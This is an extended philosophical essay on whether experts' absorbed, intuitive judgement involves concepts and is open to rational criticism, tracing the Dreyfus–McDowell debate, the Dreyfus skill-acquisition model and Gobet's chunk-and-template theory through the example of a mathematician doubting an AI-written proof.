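# Whether experts' absorbed, intuitive judgement is conceptual and open to rational criticism

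## The question and the ideas it rests on

Expert intuition is the ability of practised people to judge or act well at once, without working through rules and often without being able to say what guided them. For example, a chess master may see the right move immediately, or a mathematician may feel that a proof has gone wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements and actions involve concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at Berkeley and drew on phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), argued in *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (2006) that experts have a "nonconceptual immediate intuitive understanding". John McDowell, of the University of Pittsburgh, holds that concepts are involved even in these cases. The dispute matters in practice because people use concepts to argue, and if an expert judges without any, it is hard to see how anyone could argue with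 the judgement.

Two terms need fixing at the start. *Absorbed coping* is skilled activity that goes well while the person neither deliberates nor attends to what he or she is doing. An *intuitive verdict* is a judgement that comes at once, without conscious inference. (Kant used "intuition" for something else, roughly the way the senses present a particular thing.)

### A doubtful proof

Suppose an experienced number theorist is reading a proof that an AI system wrote. Halfway through, she stops at an inequality. She is sure the step is wrong but cannot yet say why. She tells a colleague.

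Mathematicians now have many occasions to do this. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The rest depend on human readers. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says its own audit caught the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

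The number theorist is relying on what Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, calls a "metaphorical mathematical smell", which warns people when an argument is off. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't smell bad math* reports his remarks. He made them no later than July 2025, so his claim that AI lacks this sense may be out of date, but his description of the human sense still applies.

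The colleague can believe her verdict and drop the proof, or ignore it and read on. Either way he is treating her like a smoke alarm, and he needs to know only how often she is right. He could also check the argument himself. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* estimates that checking an unfamiliar proof takes hours of line-by-line study, unless a proof assistant such as Lean can do the work. This check would show whether the step holds, but not what she had noticed.

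But he might instead ask her what she expected to find in place of the inequality, or point out that a lemma two pages back supplies the condition she thinks is missing. He might suggest that the clumsy prose has put her off. Remarks like these make sense only if her verdict is open to reasons.

### Three questions about her verdict

When an expert judges intuitively, we can ask whether concepts are involved as she judges, whether she can give her reasons afterwards, and whether reasons can change her verdict. These are the questions of concepts, of report and of correction. Most inferences from an answer to one of these questions to an answer to another are mistaken, though they are easy to make.

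A person can use concepts in a judgement without being able to report what led to it. Someone may see an inequality *as too strong*, which requires some grasp of what a strong inequality is, and still have no idea what made it look that way. A mental state can also be unconscious and still involve concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of the belief that the earth revolves around the sun. People hold this belief even while thinking about other things, and they still need the concepts that make it up.

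An hour later she says, "The constant has to depend on *n*, and here it doesn't." She has now found concepts for what bothered her, but that doesn't show that those concepts were at work when it bothered her, because she may not have needed them to have the experience. Thinking that it does is the opposite mistake, and a more tempting one. Her explanation may also be false. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that many cricket batsmen have been convinced that they keep their eye on the ball, but experiments show that they do not.

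Correction is a further question. Suppose she sleeps badly, goes back to the proof after a better night, and finds that her unease has gone. Her verdict has changed, but not for a reason. To change it for a reason, she has to consider something, such as the earlier lemma, and drop the verdict because of it. She can do this without ever learning where the verdict came from, so even if she can't report its source, she may still be able to correct it.

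Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's original verdict must involve concepts for it to be open to correction. Joseph Rouse, a contributor to a 2013 volume on the debate, separates the descriptive issue of whether concepts are actually operating from the normative issue of whether people can assess a performance by rational standards. He thinks that Dreyfus was addressing the first and McDowell the second, so their main points are compatible. The Notre Dame reviewer thinks this makes the two views look more compatible than they are. Dreyfus grants that experts evaluate what they did when things go wrong, but he holds that this evaluation is coarse and misses the fine sensitivities that prompted a particular response at a particular moment. If Dreyfus is right, the colleague can dispute the inequality with the number theorist but not whatever made her stop there.

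The answer matters a good deal. In *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, O'Connor objects to Dreyfus that if reasons have no bearing at all on absorbed action, nobody can ask whether a person is acting on the wrong reasons.

### Concepts and conceptual content

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". Someone who thinks that birds fly is using a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Concepts can be recombined, and many theorists treat the ability to recombine them as a test of having them. The philosopher Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a certain lemma is false and a certain theorem is deep must also be able to think that the lemma is deep and the theorem is false, or they don't really have the concepts.

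The test excludes some things that look like concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l*, so their hearing sorts sounds into categories. But a listener can hear an *r* without being able to think about the category *r*, so this sorting is not conceptual under the definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. People also seem to have concepts they have no word for. For example, a mathematician may recognise a type of bad argument for years before anyone names it.

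The *content* of a mental state is what the state represents, such as what someone believes or how things look to her. Content is *conceptual* when it has a form that the person could use in judging, inferring and giving reasons. An accurate description of what someone believes can therefore use only concepts that she has. Suppose a driver believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs as an arrangement of particles, but that would be a poor account of what the driver believes.

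Philosophers who accept *nonconceptual* content think that some states escape this limit. In their best-known example, a person sees the difference between two very similar reds, red-27 and red-29, but her only concept for either is *red*. Her experience then seems finer than her concepts. McDowell replies that she does have a concept that fits, which she could express by pointing and saying "that shade". Such a concept, tied to something present, is a *demonstrative concept*.

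This is partly a dispute over a word, by McDowell's own account. A dog runs from danger intelligently, and one could say that it has a concept of danger. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) prefers to keep "conceptual" for creatures with language, and describes this as a choice about how best to use a term of art. But he thinks the difference he wants the word to mark is real.

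### The space of reasons

That difference comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind". Sellars wrote that to say someone knows something is to place her state in "the logical space of reasons", which he glossed as the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". The space is a metaphor for a way of making sense of people. The colleague puts the number theorist's unease in the space of reasons if he explains it by the fact that the inequality is too strong and she can tell, but not if he explains it by the fact that she has been up since four.

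McDowell adds the condition that a person should respond to reasons *as reasons*. The fleeing dog responds to something that is in fact a reason to run, but it cannot step back from the urge and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason. McDowell argues that people can do this because language lets them state how things are, and so consider a circumstance without simply reacting to it. The number theorist can ask whether the look of that inequality is any ground for rejecting it, though McDowell's condition does not require her to have asked this already.

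### The Myth of the Given

The argument that started the dispute also comes from Sellars's essay. It is about how experience supports belief, and a simple example of perception is enough to explain it.

Someone looks at a book in daylight and comes to believe that it is green. If you ask her why, she says she can see that it is. Her seeing supports her belief, and she did not infer it from anything else.

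The next question is how seeing something can support a belief. The reasons for a belief are usually other beliefs, which need reasons too, and we would like this chain to end somewhere. An appealing candidate for the end point is a bare sensation, which a person receives without using any concept or relying on any other knowledge, but which still justifies her belief. The idea that experience could do this is called the Myth of the Given.

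On that description, a bare sensation is just an effect of light on the eye. It may cause her to believe that the book is green, but it gives her no more reason to believe this than to believe that the book is heavy or new. For her experience to give her such a reason, the book has to look green to her, and on Sellars's view this requires her to have the concept of green. Having that concept requires further knowledge, for instance that daylight is good for telling colours and that an orange street lamp is not. Even the simplest observation therefore depends on other things she knows.

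McDowell denies that someone who sees that a book is green must have quickly inferred its colour from the good light and the way the book looks. If challenged, she can say that the light is good, which helps to show that she is entitled to her claim, but she never used it as a premise. One piece of knowledge can depend on another without being inferred from it. An expert can therefore reach a verdict without inference and still be able to point to rational support for it.

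Philosophers dispute the argument that the Given is a myth. Some defenders of nonconceptual content, including Richard Heck, answer that an experience could make a belief more probable without having conceptual form. Christopher Peacocke suggests that part of having the concept *square* is being disposed to apply it in response to experiences with a certain nonconceptual content, so that someone who applies it on that basis judges rationally. Bill Brewer objects that such accounts do not explain how the person herself recognises her experience as a reason.

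The number theorist's unease raises the same difficulty. If it is a bare jolt, it may cause her to reject the step, but her colleague can ask only how reliable such jolts have been. If the step already strikes her as claiming too much, they can discuss whether it does. She may even have a counterpart to the remark about the light, since she can say that this is her field and that she has read hundreds of arguments like this one. It is less clear that this experience is as good a guide when the author is a machine. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that poor writing used to reveal poor mathematicians, and that "AI has broken that signal".

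The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that an observer can have knowledge without being able to defend herself, or even thinking herself reliable, as long as somebody else, a scorekeeper, is in a position to vouch for her reliability. For an expert's hunches, the scorekeeper could be a colleague who had tallied her past ones. McDowell thinks this abandons what was distinctive in Sellars, for whom the knower must herself be aware of her authority.

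### Fast, automatic, unreflective, non-conceptual

*Fast*, *automatic*, *unreflective* and *non-conceptual* mean different things, though writers on expertise often use them as if they came as a set. *Fast* describes how long a process takes, and *automatic* describes how much attention it needs. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) cites the psychologists Schneider and Shiffrin, who define automatic processing as a learned sequence that the right input sets off and that then runs without straining the mind's limited capacity or necessarily demanding attention. Controlled processing needs attention and usually goes one step at a time. Schneider and Shiffrin's evidence came from very simple detection and search tasks, which are very different from refereeing a proof. A person acts *unreflectively* when she is not thinking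 about herself or what she is doing. *Non-conceptual* describes the content of her mental state.

A driver who glances at the word "exit" above a ramp understands it quickly, automatically and without reflection, but she still needs the concept of an exit to do so. When she hears an *r* on the radio, her hearing is just as quick, automatic and unreflective, yet it need not involve a concept of that sound. Someone who spends ten minutes comparing two paint samples is slow and attentive, and may be well aware of what she is doing, but if the defenders of nonconceptual content are right, she sees shades for which she has no concepts.

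A person acting without reflection can likewise be aware of things they could think about. Jean-Paul Sartre described running after a streetcar with no thought of himself, though he was keenly aware of the streetcar. So a finding that experts decide in under a second, or with little effort, does not show whether they used concepts. Nor does the claim that experts follow no conscious rules, because a person can apply a concept without having a rule in mind.

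### How the debate unfolded

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote their report on the stages of skill for the US Air Force in 1980 and presented the model to a wider public in *Mind over Machine* (1986). McDowell's *Mind and World*, which argues that perception is conceptual, came out in 1994. Hubert Dreyfus attacked it in his 2005 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. According to Carl Sachs's 2014 review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, Dreyfus and McDowell met at another of the association's meetings in 2006 and published their exchange in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007. The volume Sachs reviewed, edited by Joseph Schear in 2013, contains new statements from both men and essays by other philosophers. The Notre Dame reviewer complained mainly that the debate had weak empirical grounding, and that Dreyfus in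 particular had engaged little with the large body of research on skill and expertise.

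## How the Dreyfus model says experts come to act without rules

Hubert Dreyfus's account of expertise comes from a theory of how people learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus set it out in a 1980 report, which they wrote as groundwork for assessing a proposed way of training aircrew to handle emergencies. The brothers thought that people who learn a skill from an instructor or a manual start with abstract rules, which experience of particular cases gradually replaces. This reversed the accepted view at the time, which they credit to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that learners progress from the concrete to the abstract. Their theory does not cover skills that people pick up by imitation and trial and error, such as walking.

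### One pilot, from novice to master

Suppose a student is learning to fly. Her instructor starts by breaking the task into *context-free features*, which are things she can recognise without any experience of flying, such as an instrument reading or the tilt of the horizon. He then gives her rules for moving the controls in response to these features. At this stage she is a novice, and she improves by following the rules more closely.

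After much real flying, she starts to notice recurring patterns, such as being too high on the approach to the runway or the aircraft being about to stall. The brothers call these patterns *aspects*. Her instructor has to point out clear examples of an aspect until she can recognise the next one herself, because he cannot teach it by listing features. He can then give her *guidelines*, which are principles about what to do when an aspect is present. Guidelines treat every aspect as equally important. In 1980 the brothers called this second stage competence.

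At the third stage, proficiency, she sees whole situations in light of a long-term goal. If she means to land, her height and her angle to the runway stand out, and she ignores the ground beyond the far end. If the approach goes badly and she considers breaking it off to try again, that ground becomes important. The aircraft may be in the same place in both cases, but the brothers count these as two different situations because she sees them from different perspectives. To decide what to do, she still needs a principle, called a *maxim*, that takes into account which aspects of the situation matter most.

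An expert pilot has met so many situations that she now associates a response with each kind. She responds to what she sees without applying a principle. Pilots said that after this change they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying. The Dreyfus brothers add that an expert who suddenly reflects on what she is doing flies worse and has the disconcerting sense of operating a complicated machine.

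Mastery, the last stage, is the Dreyfus brothers' term for moments when an expert, such as a pilot, becomes so absorbed that she stops monitoring her performance. The energy that went into monitoring then goes into flying, and she flies better than usual without gaining any new mental capacity.

### The four mental functions

The Dreyfus brothers explain the five stages using four mental functions, each of which has a primitive and a sophisticated form. Between one stage and the next, one function changes from primitive to sophisticated.

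| Mental function | Novice | Competent | Proficient | Expert | Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | **Situational** | Situational | Situational | Situational |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | **Holistic** | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | **Intuitive** | Intuitive |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | **Absorbed** |

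The learner's recollection becomes situational when she can recognise something by its likeness to cases she has met. Her recognition becomes holistic when she takes in a whole situation at once instead of assembling it from parts. Her decisions become intuitive when they come with the recognition, without any need to calculate. Her awareness becomes absorbed when she stops watching herself.

Four functions with two forms each could combine in sixteen ways. The brothers allow only five, because they hold that nobody reaches the sophisticated form of one function without first reaching it in all the functions above it in the table. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking may be a counterexample. She responds as immediately as any expert, but to a single context-free feature that she learned to recognise in her first lesson.

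The table also separates intuitive decision-making from absorption, which later discussions tend to treat as the same thing. In 1980 the expert decides intuitively but still monitors what she is doing, and only the master is absorbed. The absorbed coping of the later debate therefore belongs in the last column. The brothers did not keep strictly to this distinction even in 1980, since their expert pilot already seems to have stopped thinking about the aircraft.

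### What changed after 1980

Within a year, Stuart Dreyfus (1981) had revised the stages in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, which applied the model to business managers. He renamed the second stage "advanced beginner" and gave its old name, "competence", to a new third stage, at which the learner deliberately chooses a plan and lets it determine what matters. A competent chess player might decide to attack on the king's side and then look for moves that weaken the king's defences, paying little attention to the weaknesses he creates in his own position. A proficient player no longer has to choose a plan, because one occurs to him when he looks at the board, but he still works out the move.

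This version no longer includes mastery or the row for awareness, and it treats absorption as a feature of ordinary expertise. Stuart Dreyfus describes a driver, deep in conversation, who senses that he is taking a wet bend too fast and slows down until the speed feels right, without ever being aware of having done so.

The brothers kept these five stages in *Mind over Machine* in 1986, and Stuart Dreyfus summarised them in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004). B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus brought mastery back as a sixth stage in their 2021 chapter "Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition", but they gave it a new meaning. A master is now dissatisfied with ordinary expertise and tries overlooked ways of doing things, even if her performance suffers for a while. One of their examples is the basketball player Stephen Curry, who made the three-point shot central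 to the game. They also give emotion a larger role. In this version, beginners are detached, competent performers start to feel joy or regret at how things turn out, and nobody gets further without taking the risk of letting go of the rules.

It is hard to see what observation prompted these revisions, though they are not a fault in themselves. The Dreyfus brothers could insert a stage in 1981 and remove another because their evidence did not determine how many stages there were.

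### The evidence for the model

The Dreyfus brothers relied mainly on descriptions by people who had learned a skill. David Sudnow, a trained ethnographer, had written a detailed account of teaching himself to improvise jazz at the piano. The brothers adapted his stages to learning a foreign language, which they expected more readers to know about, so their description of the language learner is partly an analogy with a pianist. Their account of chess drew on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had reported that beginners and experienced players perceive the board differently. They used training manuals and interviews with pilots for their account of flying, but they do not say how many pilots they interviewed or what they asked them.

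Dreyfus and Dreyfus knew that their evidence would look thin beside laboratory work, but they argued that experimenters who strip a task of everything familiar remove what experts rely on. They cited research by Konečni and Ebbesen on judges who set bail and passed sentence. In an experiment the judges followed the published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended. This is a good reason to be careful with experiments on experts, though it is weaker evidence for the model, because a judge who goes along with the probation officer may be following a very simple rule.

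The Dreyfus brothers did accept one laboratory result. Experimenters asked 24 people to imagine sorting post and to check the rule that a sealed letter must carry a fivepenny stamp. The participants saw four envelopes, some from the front and some from the back, and had to pick those they needed to turn over. Twenty-two got it right, but only seven of the same people solved a problem of the same logical form with arbitrary symbols. The brothers took this to show how much people depend on concrete experience, even on problems that logic alone could solve. But none of the participants was becoming an expert, and the brothers report that psychologists disagreed about why the envelopes helped.

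Stuart Dreyfus went further in 1981 and asked readers to test the model against their own memories of learning to drive or play chess. He accepted that people are unreliable about which facts and rules they have learned, but thought they could tell whether their decisions had become faster, easier and less deliberate. That distinction seems fair, but it limits what he can conclude, because a driver who notices that she no longer consults a rule cannot tell whether her brain still uses it.

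When discussing how learners come to recognise aspects, the brothers admit that they have no argument in principle against the idea that the brain stores abstract rules and applies them unconsciously to context-free features. They say only that there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for it, and find it more plausible that the brain keeps some record of its own earlier states without breaking it into separate pieces of information. Twelve years later, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) still called the hidden-rules view implausible but "not provably mistaken". They found it implausible because experts are very fast, programs built from experts' supposed rules had never matched the experts, and artificial neural networks could behave fairly intelligently without applying any theory of the subject.

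Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus changed their minds several times about what the brain does instead of following rules. They first compared it to a hologram, then to a neural network, and Stuart later turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. Their description of the expert stayed much the same throughout, so it does not seem to depend on any of these mechanisms.

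### Chunks and templates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought he could explain the same expertise with much simpler mechanisms. The psychologists Gobet and Chassy describe his account in *Expertise and Intuition* before offering their own improvement on it. Simon started from the fact that experts, like everyone else, can attend to only one thing at a time and hold only a few items in short-term memory.

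According to Simon, practice gives chess players a large stock of *chunks*. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person recognises as a unit, such as a group of pawns around a castled king. The player also links chunks to actions. He may learn that a bishop sacrifice is worth considering when the pawns are arranged in a certain way. When he meets that arrangement again, he recognises it and recalls from memory a move he first found by slow problem solving. The move is good in many similar positions but perhaps not in this one, so he may still need to calculate.

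Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that a chess position contains several chunks, which would suggest several moves, and that Simon's account did not explain how the player chooses one. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that Simon's chunks were too small to help much in solving problems, and that experts store things in long-term memory faster than the account allows.

Gobet and Simon responded by proposing the *template*. A chunk that recurs often enough develops into a larger structure with a fixed core and some open slots. The core might be the usual arrangement of pieces in a well-known opening, with a slot for a pawn that stands on different squares in different games. A master who recognises the opening immediately knows where most of the pieces are and only has to fill in the slots.

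Gobet and his colleagues built much of this into a computer program, CHREST, which learns by scanning positions from masters' games. Its simulated eye lands on a square and takes in at most 25 squares around it. The program passes the pieces it finds there through a network of tests, such as whether there is a white pawn on f2, until it reaches a stored chunk. If the chunk lacks a detail that is on the board, the program adds it. If the chunk and the board conflict, the program adds a new branch to the network. The largest chunk it has found so far then guides where the eye goes next, so what the program has already learned affects which parts of the board it takes in.

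In simulated time, creating a new branch always takes eight seconds, adding to an existing chunk takes two, and filling a slot in a template takes only a quarter of a second. Gobet and Chassy use these differences to explain why a master can take in a position at a glance and a novice cannot. The program's simulated eye rests on each spot for an average of 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters.

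A related program, CHUMP, links patterns of pieces to moves. When the patterns suggest different moves, it chooses by counting how many patterns favour each move and how often that move went with each pattern in the games it learned from. This answers the brothers' question about how one move is chosen over the others, although CHUMP played rather badly. It was better at judging the general character of a position than at tactics, which require looking ahead.

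The Dreyfus brothers and Gobet and Chassy agree that expertise takes long practice, and that an expert often sees what to do without working it out. They disagree about whether this recognition has parts. The brothers think an expert responds to a situation as an unanalysable whole. Gobet and Chassy accept that a chess master may see the whole board as a unit, but they think he builds that unit from smaller ones. They point out that stronger players remember slightly more than weaker ones even when the pieces are placed at random. Such a board contains occasional familiar fragments but no familiar whole to recognise.

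In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus (2014) replied that these experiments test the wrong skill. Chase and Simon asked players to reconstruct positions after seeing them for a few seconds. Dreyfus grants that chunks probably explain how players do this, but nobody spends years practising it, and playing chess is a different skill. He attributes real expertise to procedural memory, the system by which people learn how to do things. People with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text without remembering any of the practice sessions, which suggests that they do not rely on stored memories of past cases. Dreyfus also cites a study in which people spent 15 weeks learning a simplified form of shogi, or Japanese chess. As they improved at choosing moves quickly, activity increased in brain areas associated with procedural memory.

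Dreyfus's point about reconstruction is fair, though CHUMP does choose moves. The brain evidence is weaker than he suggests. It may show where a skill is stored, but a link between a pattern and a move could just as easily be stored there. The two theories were also once closer than the quarrel implies. In a note to the same chapter, Dreyfus says that the explanation he and his brother gave in 1986 was similar to Simon's, except that they insisted on holistic recognition.

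### Whether there are stages, and whether experts analyse

Gobet and Chassy also doubt that learners pass through stages. It is notoriously hard to show that any kind of development happens in distinct steps, and they find the evidence for these ones poor. They add that someone can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfus brothers had admitted that a person's level may vary from problem to problem. Gobet and Chassy reply that "stage" is then only a suggestive way of speaking, and that the model loses much of what it was supposed to contribute.

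The second objection is less damaging than it looks, because a doctor might be an expert with hearts and a beginner with skin and still move through the same steps in the same order with each. The model does need evidence of that order. The best candidate is Patricia Benner's work on nursing, which used group interviews, detailed observation and personal histories. These methods can show that experienced nurses see their patients differently from new ones, but they are less suited to showing that nobody skips a step or that the change is not gradual.

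Gobet and Chassy also object that experts do not simply become less abstract. In physics, novices go by the surface features of a problem, while experts see the underlying principle. Gobet and Chassy think that experts both recognise concrete patterns faster and think more abstractly. If so, the Dreyfus brothers were right that much of expertise comes from experience of cases, but wrong to suppose that abstract understanding drops away as experts gain that experience.

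Finally, they complain that the model neglects analysis. Chess masters look ahead, and they play worse when they have less time to do it. In 2018 Gobet went further, writing that, according to the brothers, experts do not search or think analytically at all. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature. The brothers' often quoted remark that experts don't make decisions begins "When things are proceeding normally", and *Mind over Machine* has a section on how experts deliberate when they are unsure. Even the 1981 paper mentions that a chess expert's calculations follow the move that first occurs to him.

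Dreyfus and Rousse are right about what the texts say, but Gobet and Chassy had made a more careful point in 2009. They acknowledged that the Dreyfus brothers leave room for analysis, but complained that the model does not explain how intuition and analysis work together. In Gobet and Chassy's own theory, the two alternate. A player recognises a pattern, looks ahead from it, and then recognises something in the imagined position. Stuart Dreyfus describes a similar process in chess, where a master works through a series of moves and evaluates the resulting position intuitively. He regards chess as a special case because a future position is as definite as the present one, and managers and nurses have no such definite future positions to evaluate. Dreyfus and Rousse do not reply to the objection about stages.

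### What follows about concepts

Even if the model were entirely right, it would show only that experts normally act without consulting rules or weighing options. In that case, if the number theorist's colleague asked her which rule the inequality had broken, he might be asking about something that played no part in her verdict.

Acting without rules would not show that an expert judged without concepts, and one of Stuart Dreyfus's own examples helps to explain why. He observes that a small child who has seen enough coloured things can call a patch "green" without analysing it into parts or applying a rule. He is right that this is recognition without analysis, but if the child can also wonder whether her shoes are green, she is using a concept when she calls the patch green.

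The same goes for the aspects that learners meet at the second stage. A chess player learns to see "weakness on the king's side" from examples, and perhaps nobody could define it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus still call it a concept in their 1992 paper. They suggest that it is whatever the brain's activity has in common across all the examples, and that there may be no more abstract way to describe it. So they accept that people can have concepts that no one could turn into rules.

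To conclude from this that expertise involves no concepts, the Dreyfuses would have to show that the expert stops using the concepts she learned along the way. The 1980 table doesn't imply this, since recollection stays situational from the second column to the last. In 1992 they claim that what goes on in an expert's brain can no longer be described in terms of a theory of the subject. But that claim is about neurons, and the question about the number theorist is how the inequality looked to her, which could have been too strong whatever her neurons were doing. One critic argues in *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise* that the model cannot even account for how experts recognise objects, because that recognition depends on their conceptual knowledge.

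The chunk theory would not show that McDowell is right either. Gobet and Chassy assume that people are unaware of the information and processes they use to recognise a pattern. A player may therefore have thousands of chunks that affect where he looks and which moves occur to him, without being able to think about any of them. A program could reproduce his eye movements whether or not he can reason with these chunks, so its success would not show whether they are conceptual.

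## Dreyfus's case that absorbed coping is not conceptual

The skill model doesn't settle whether experts use concepts when they act, so Dreyfus needed other arguments. He took most of them from the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Jean-Paul Sartre. McDowell holds that concepts are involved in everything a rational adult perceives or intentionally does, so Dreyfus needs only one kind of skilled activity without them to refute him.

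### How Dreyfus's target moved

In 2005 Dreyfus objected to McDowell's account of *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, on the grounds that a wise person responds to the concrete situation. He was assuming that concepts are always general. McDowell answered that concepts can also be specific to a situation. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) accepted the correction and called his assumption an embarrassing start to the debate.

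Dreyfus also admitted that he had misread McDowell as holding that the mind is at its best when it stands back from activity. McDowell had protested that he opposed exactly this view. Dreyfus now said he should have attacked subjectivity instead, meaning the idea that whenever a person acts, an "I" is aware of acting. He also regretted not having distinguished earlier between being *absorbed* in an activity and being *involved* in it while still monitoring it. Someone learning a skill or taking advice from a coach is involved in this sense.

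By 2013 Dreyfus's target had changed again. According to Sachs's review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, Dreyfus now read McDowell as arguing that the mind must be at some distance from the world to relate to it at all. Dreyfus replied that absorbed coping involves no such distance.

Dreyfus's misreadings do not count against the arguments he kept, but they do narrow the dispute. After 2007 both men accepted that concepts need not be general rules and that thinking can be part of wholehearted action. So Dreyfus now has to show either that absorbed activity contains nothing for even a situation-specific concept to pick out, or that it involves no "I" to use one.

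### Solicitations and motor intentionality

Dreyfus's positive account depends on a distinction between affordances and solicitations. A door affords going out to anyone with the right sort of body and skills, whether or not they want to leave. A *solicitation* is what a person responds to when she is on her way out and the doorknob draws her hand into its shape. It exists only in relation to what she is doing at the time. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus takes from Merleau-Ponty the idea that people encounter more solicitations, and more finely differentiated ones, as they refine a skill. In this account, some responses to a situation are called for and others are out of place, as Rouse puts it in *Coping with Intentionality*, so the situation is not a list of options.

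Philosophers call a mental state *intentional* when it is about something or directed at something. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, contrast Dreyfus with John Searle. According to Searle, someone who acts intentionally has a mental state that represents her goal and causes her body to move, and she succeeds if the result matches what she intended. Dreyfus thought that much purposive activity involves no such state. People roll over in bed, gesture while they talk, and sometimes make all the right turns on a familiar route without knowing that they are doing so. Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus called this *motor intentionality*. Such activity is directed at the situation and can succeed or fail, although the person does not represent a goal.

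On Dreyfus's account, an action can fail even if the person had no goal in mind. Someone looking at a large painting, for example, shifts about until she can see it well, without needing to picture the right distance beforehand. Something feels off while she is too close, and she feels a pull to move until she reaches a good spot. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, made this tendency to get a "maximal grip" on things one of the two central ideas in his account of skill.

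This explains how an action can succeed or fail without a blueprint, but it does not show that the person uses no concepts. The viewer was trying to get a better look at a painting. Similarly, a driver who turned right without noticing can later say that she was avoiding the traffic, and she will regard that goal as her own. She may not have represented a goal at each turn, but her idea of where she was going could still have shaped the whole drive. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest that Dreyfus mainly wanted to offer a description at least as plausible as the standard one. That would be a weaker claim than Dreyfus usually made, because it would leave McDowell's view as a possible option.

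### Equipment that withdraws

Heidegger's example is a hammer. When it is too heavy for the job, the carpenter notices it *as* too heavy, and Dreyfus agrees that she is then using a concept. When the work goes well, he says, the hammer "withdraws". His argument runs as follows:

1. A person absorbed in using equipment does not experience it *as* anything, such as a doorknob or a heavy object.
2. To apply a concept to something in experience is to experience it as something.
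3. So a person absorbed in using equipment applies no concept to it.

It is hard to check whether the doorknob is absent from her experience in this way, because if she attends to it, she sees a doorknob. Dreyfus answers that her earlier way of taking account of it was not a faint or implicit version of seeing it as a doorknob. He may be right, but she could not confirm this by looking more carefully.

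Even if he is right, his argument covers only the equipment. While the hammer withdraws, the carpenter may be well aware of the shelf she is putting up. The number theorist with the doubtful proof probably doesn't notice the typeface or the individual symbols while she is reading fluently. But she is following an argument, and it is hard to say what that involves without mentioning what she takes each step to claim. Dreyfus's conclusion would apply to her only if the argument she is following also withdrew.

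### Merging with the situation

Dreyfus makes this larger claim when he says that in full absorption a person merges with her situation. Joseph Schear, who edited the 2013 volume, reconstructed the argument behind it, and the review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his version. Someone who judges that spring has begun is thinking about spring. Someone who intentionally walks across the street has walking across the street as the object of her action. Each has a definite topic, or *thinkable object*, that she can give reasons about. The argument is then:

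1. Reasons need a thinkable object, which the person can hold on to and identify again.
2. In fully absorbed coping a person is aware of no such objects, only of forces that attract and repel her.
3. She cannot hold on to these forces and identify them again, even in memory.
4. So in fully absorbed coping there is nothing for reasons to be about.

This argument is harder to answer than the one about equipment, because it also rules out finding concepts for the experience afterwards. Heras Escribano (2014), in *Razón y experiencia*, thinks it may be Dreyfus's most powerful argument. In his view, Dreyfus's appeal to experts fails once McDowell denies that using concepts means following explicit rules. But if people really merge with their situations, part of their experience could never become part of a judgement. Schear himself thinks the argument defeats the view that rationality is *the*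 essence of human beings, but not the weaker view that it is one of our essential capacities.

Sartre's run for the streetcar, which Dreyfus often cites, doesn't fit the merging argument, because Sartre was aware of the streetcar and could have thought about it. The Notre Dame reviewer distinguishes this experience from the pure responsiveness Dreyfus has in mind, in which no object is present. Dreyfus accepts that people can be aware of objects and affordances during absorbed coping, but he doesn't think this is typical of skilled action. The argument therefore applies only when objects disappear from experience along with the self, and the streetcar example doesn't show how often that happens.

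The third step is also doubtful. A solicitation depends on what a person is doing, but it can still recur. She leaves the room most days, and each time the doorknob draws her hand. Dreyfus picks out that pull when he describes it. He could reply that he has described only a general kind of solicitation, not whatever shaped her grip on this occasion. That is plausible, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that some of what guides her is too fine for her to single out.

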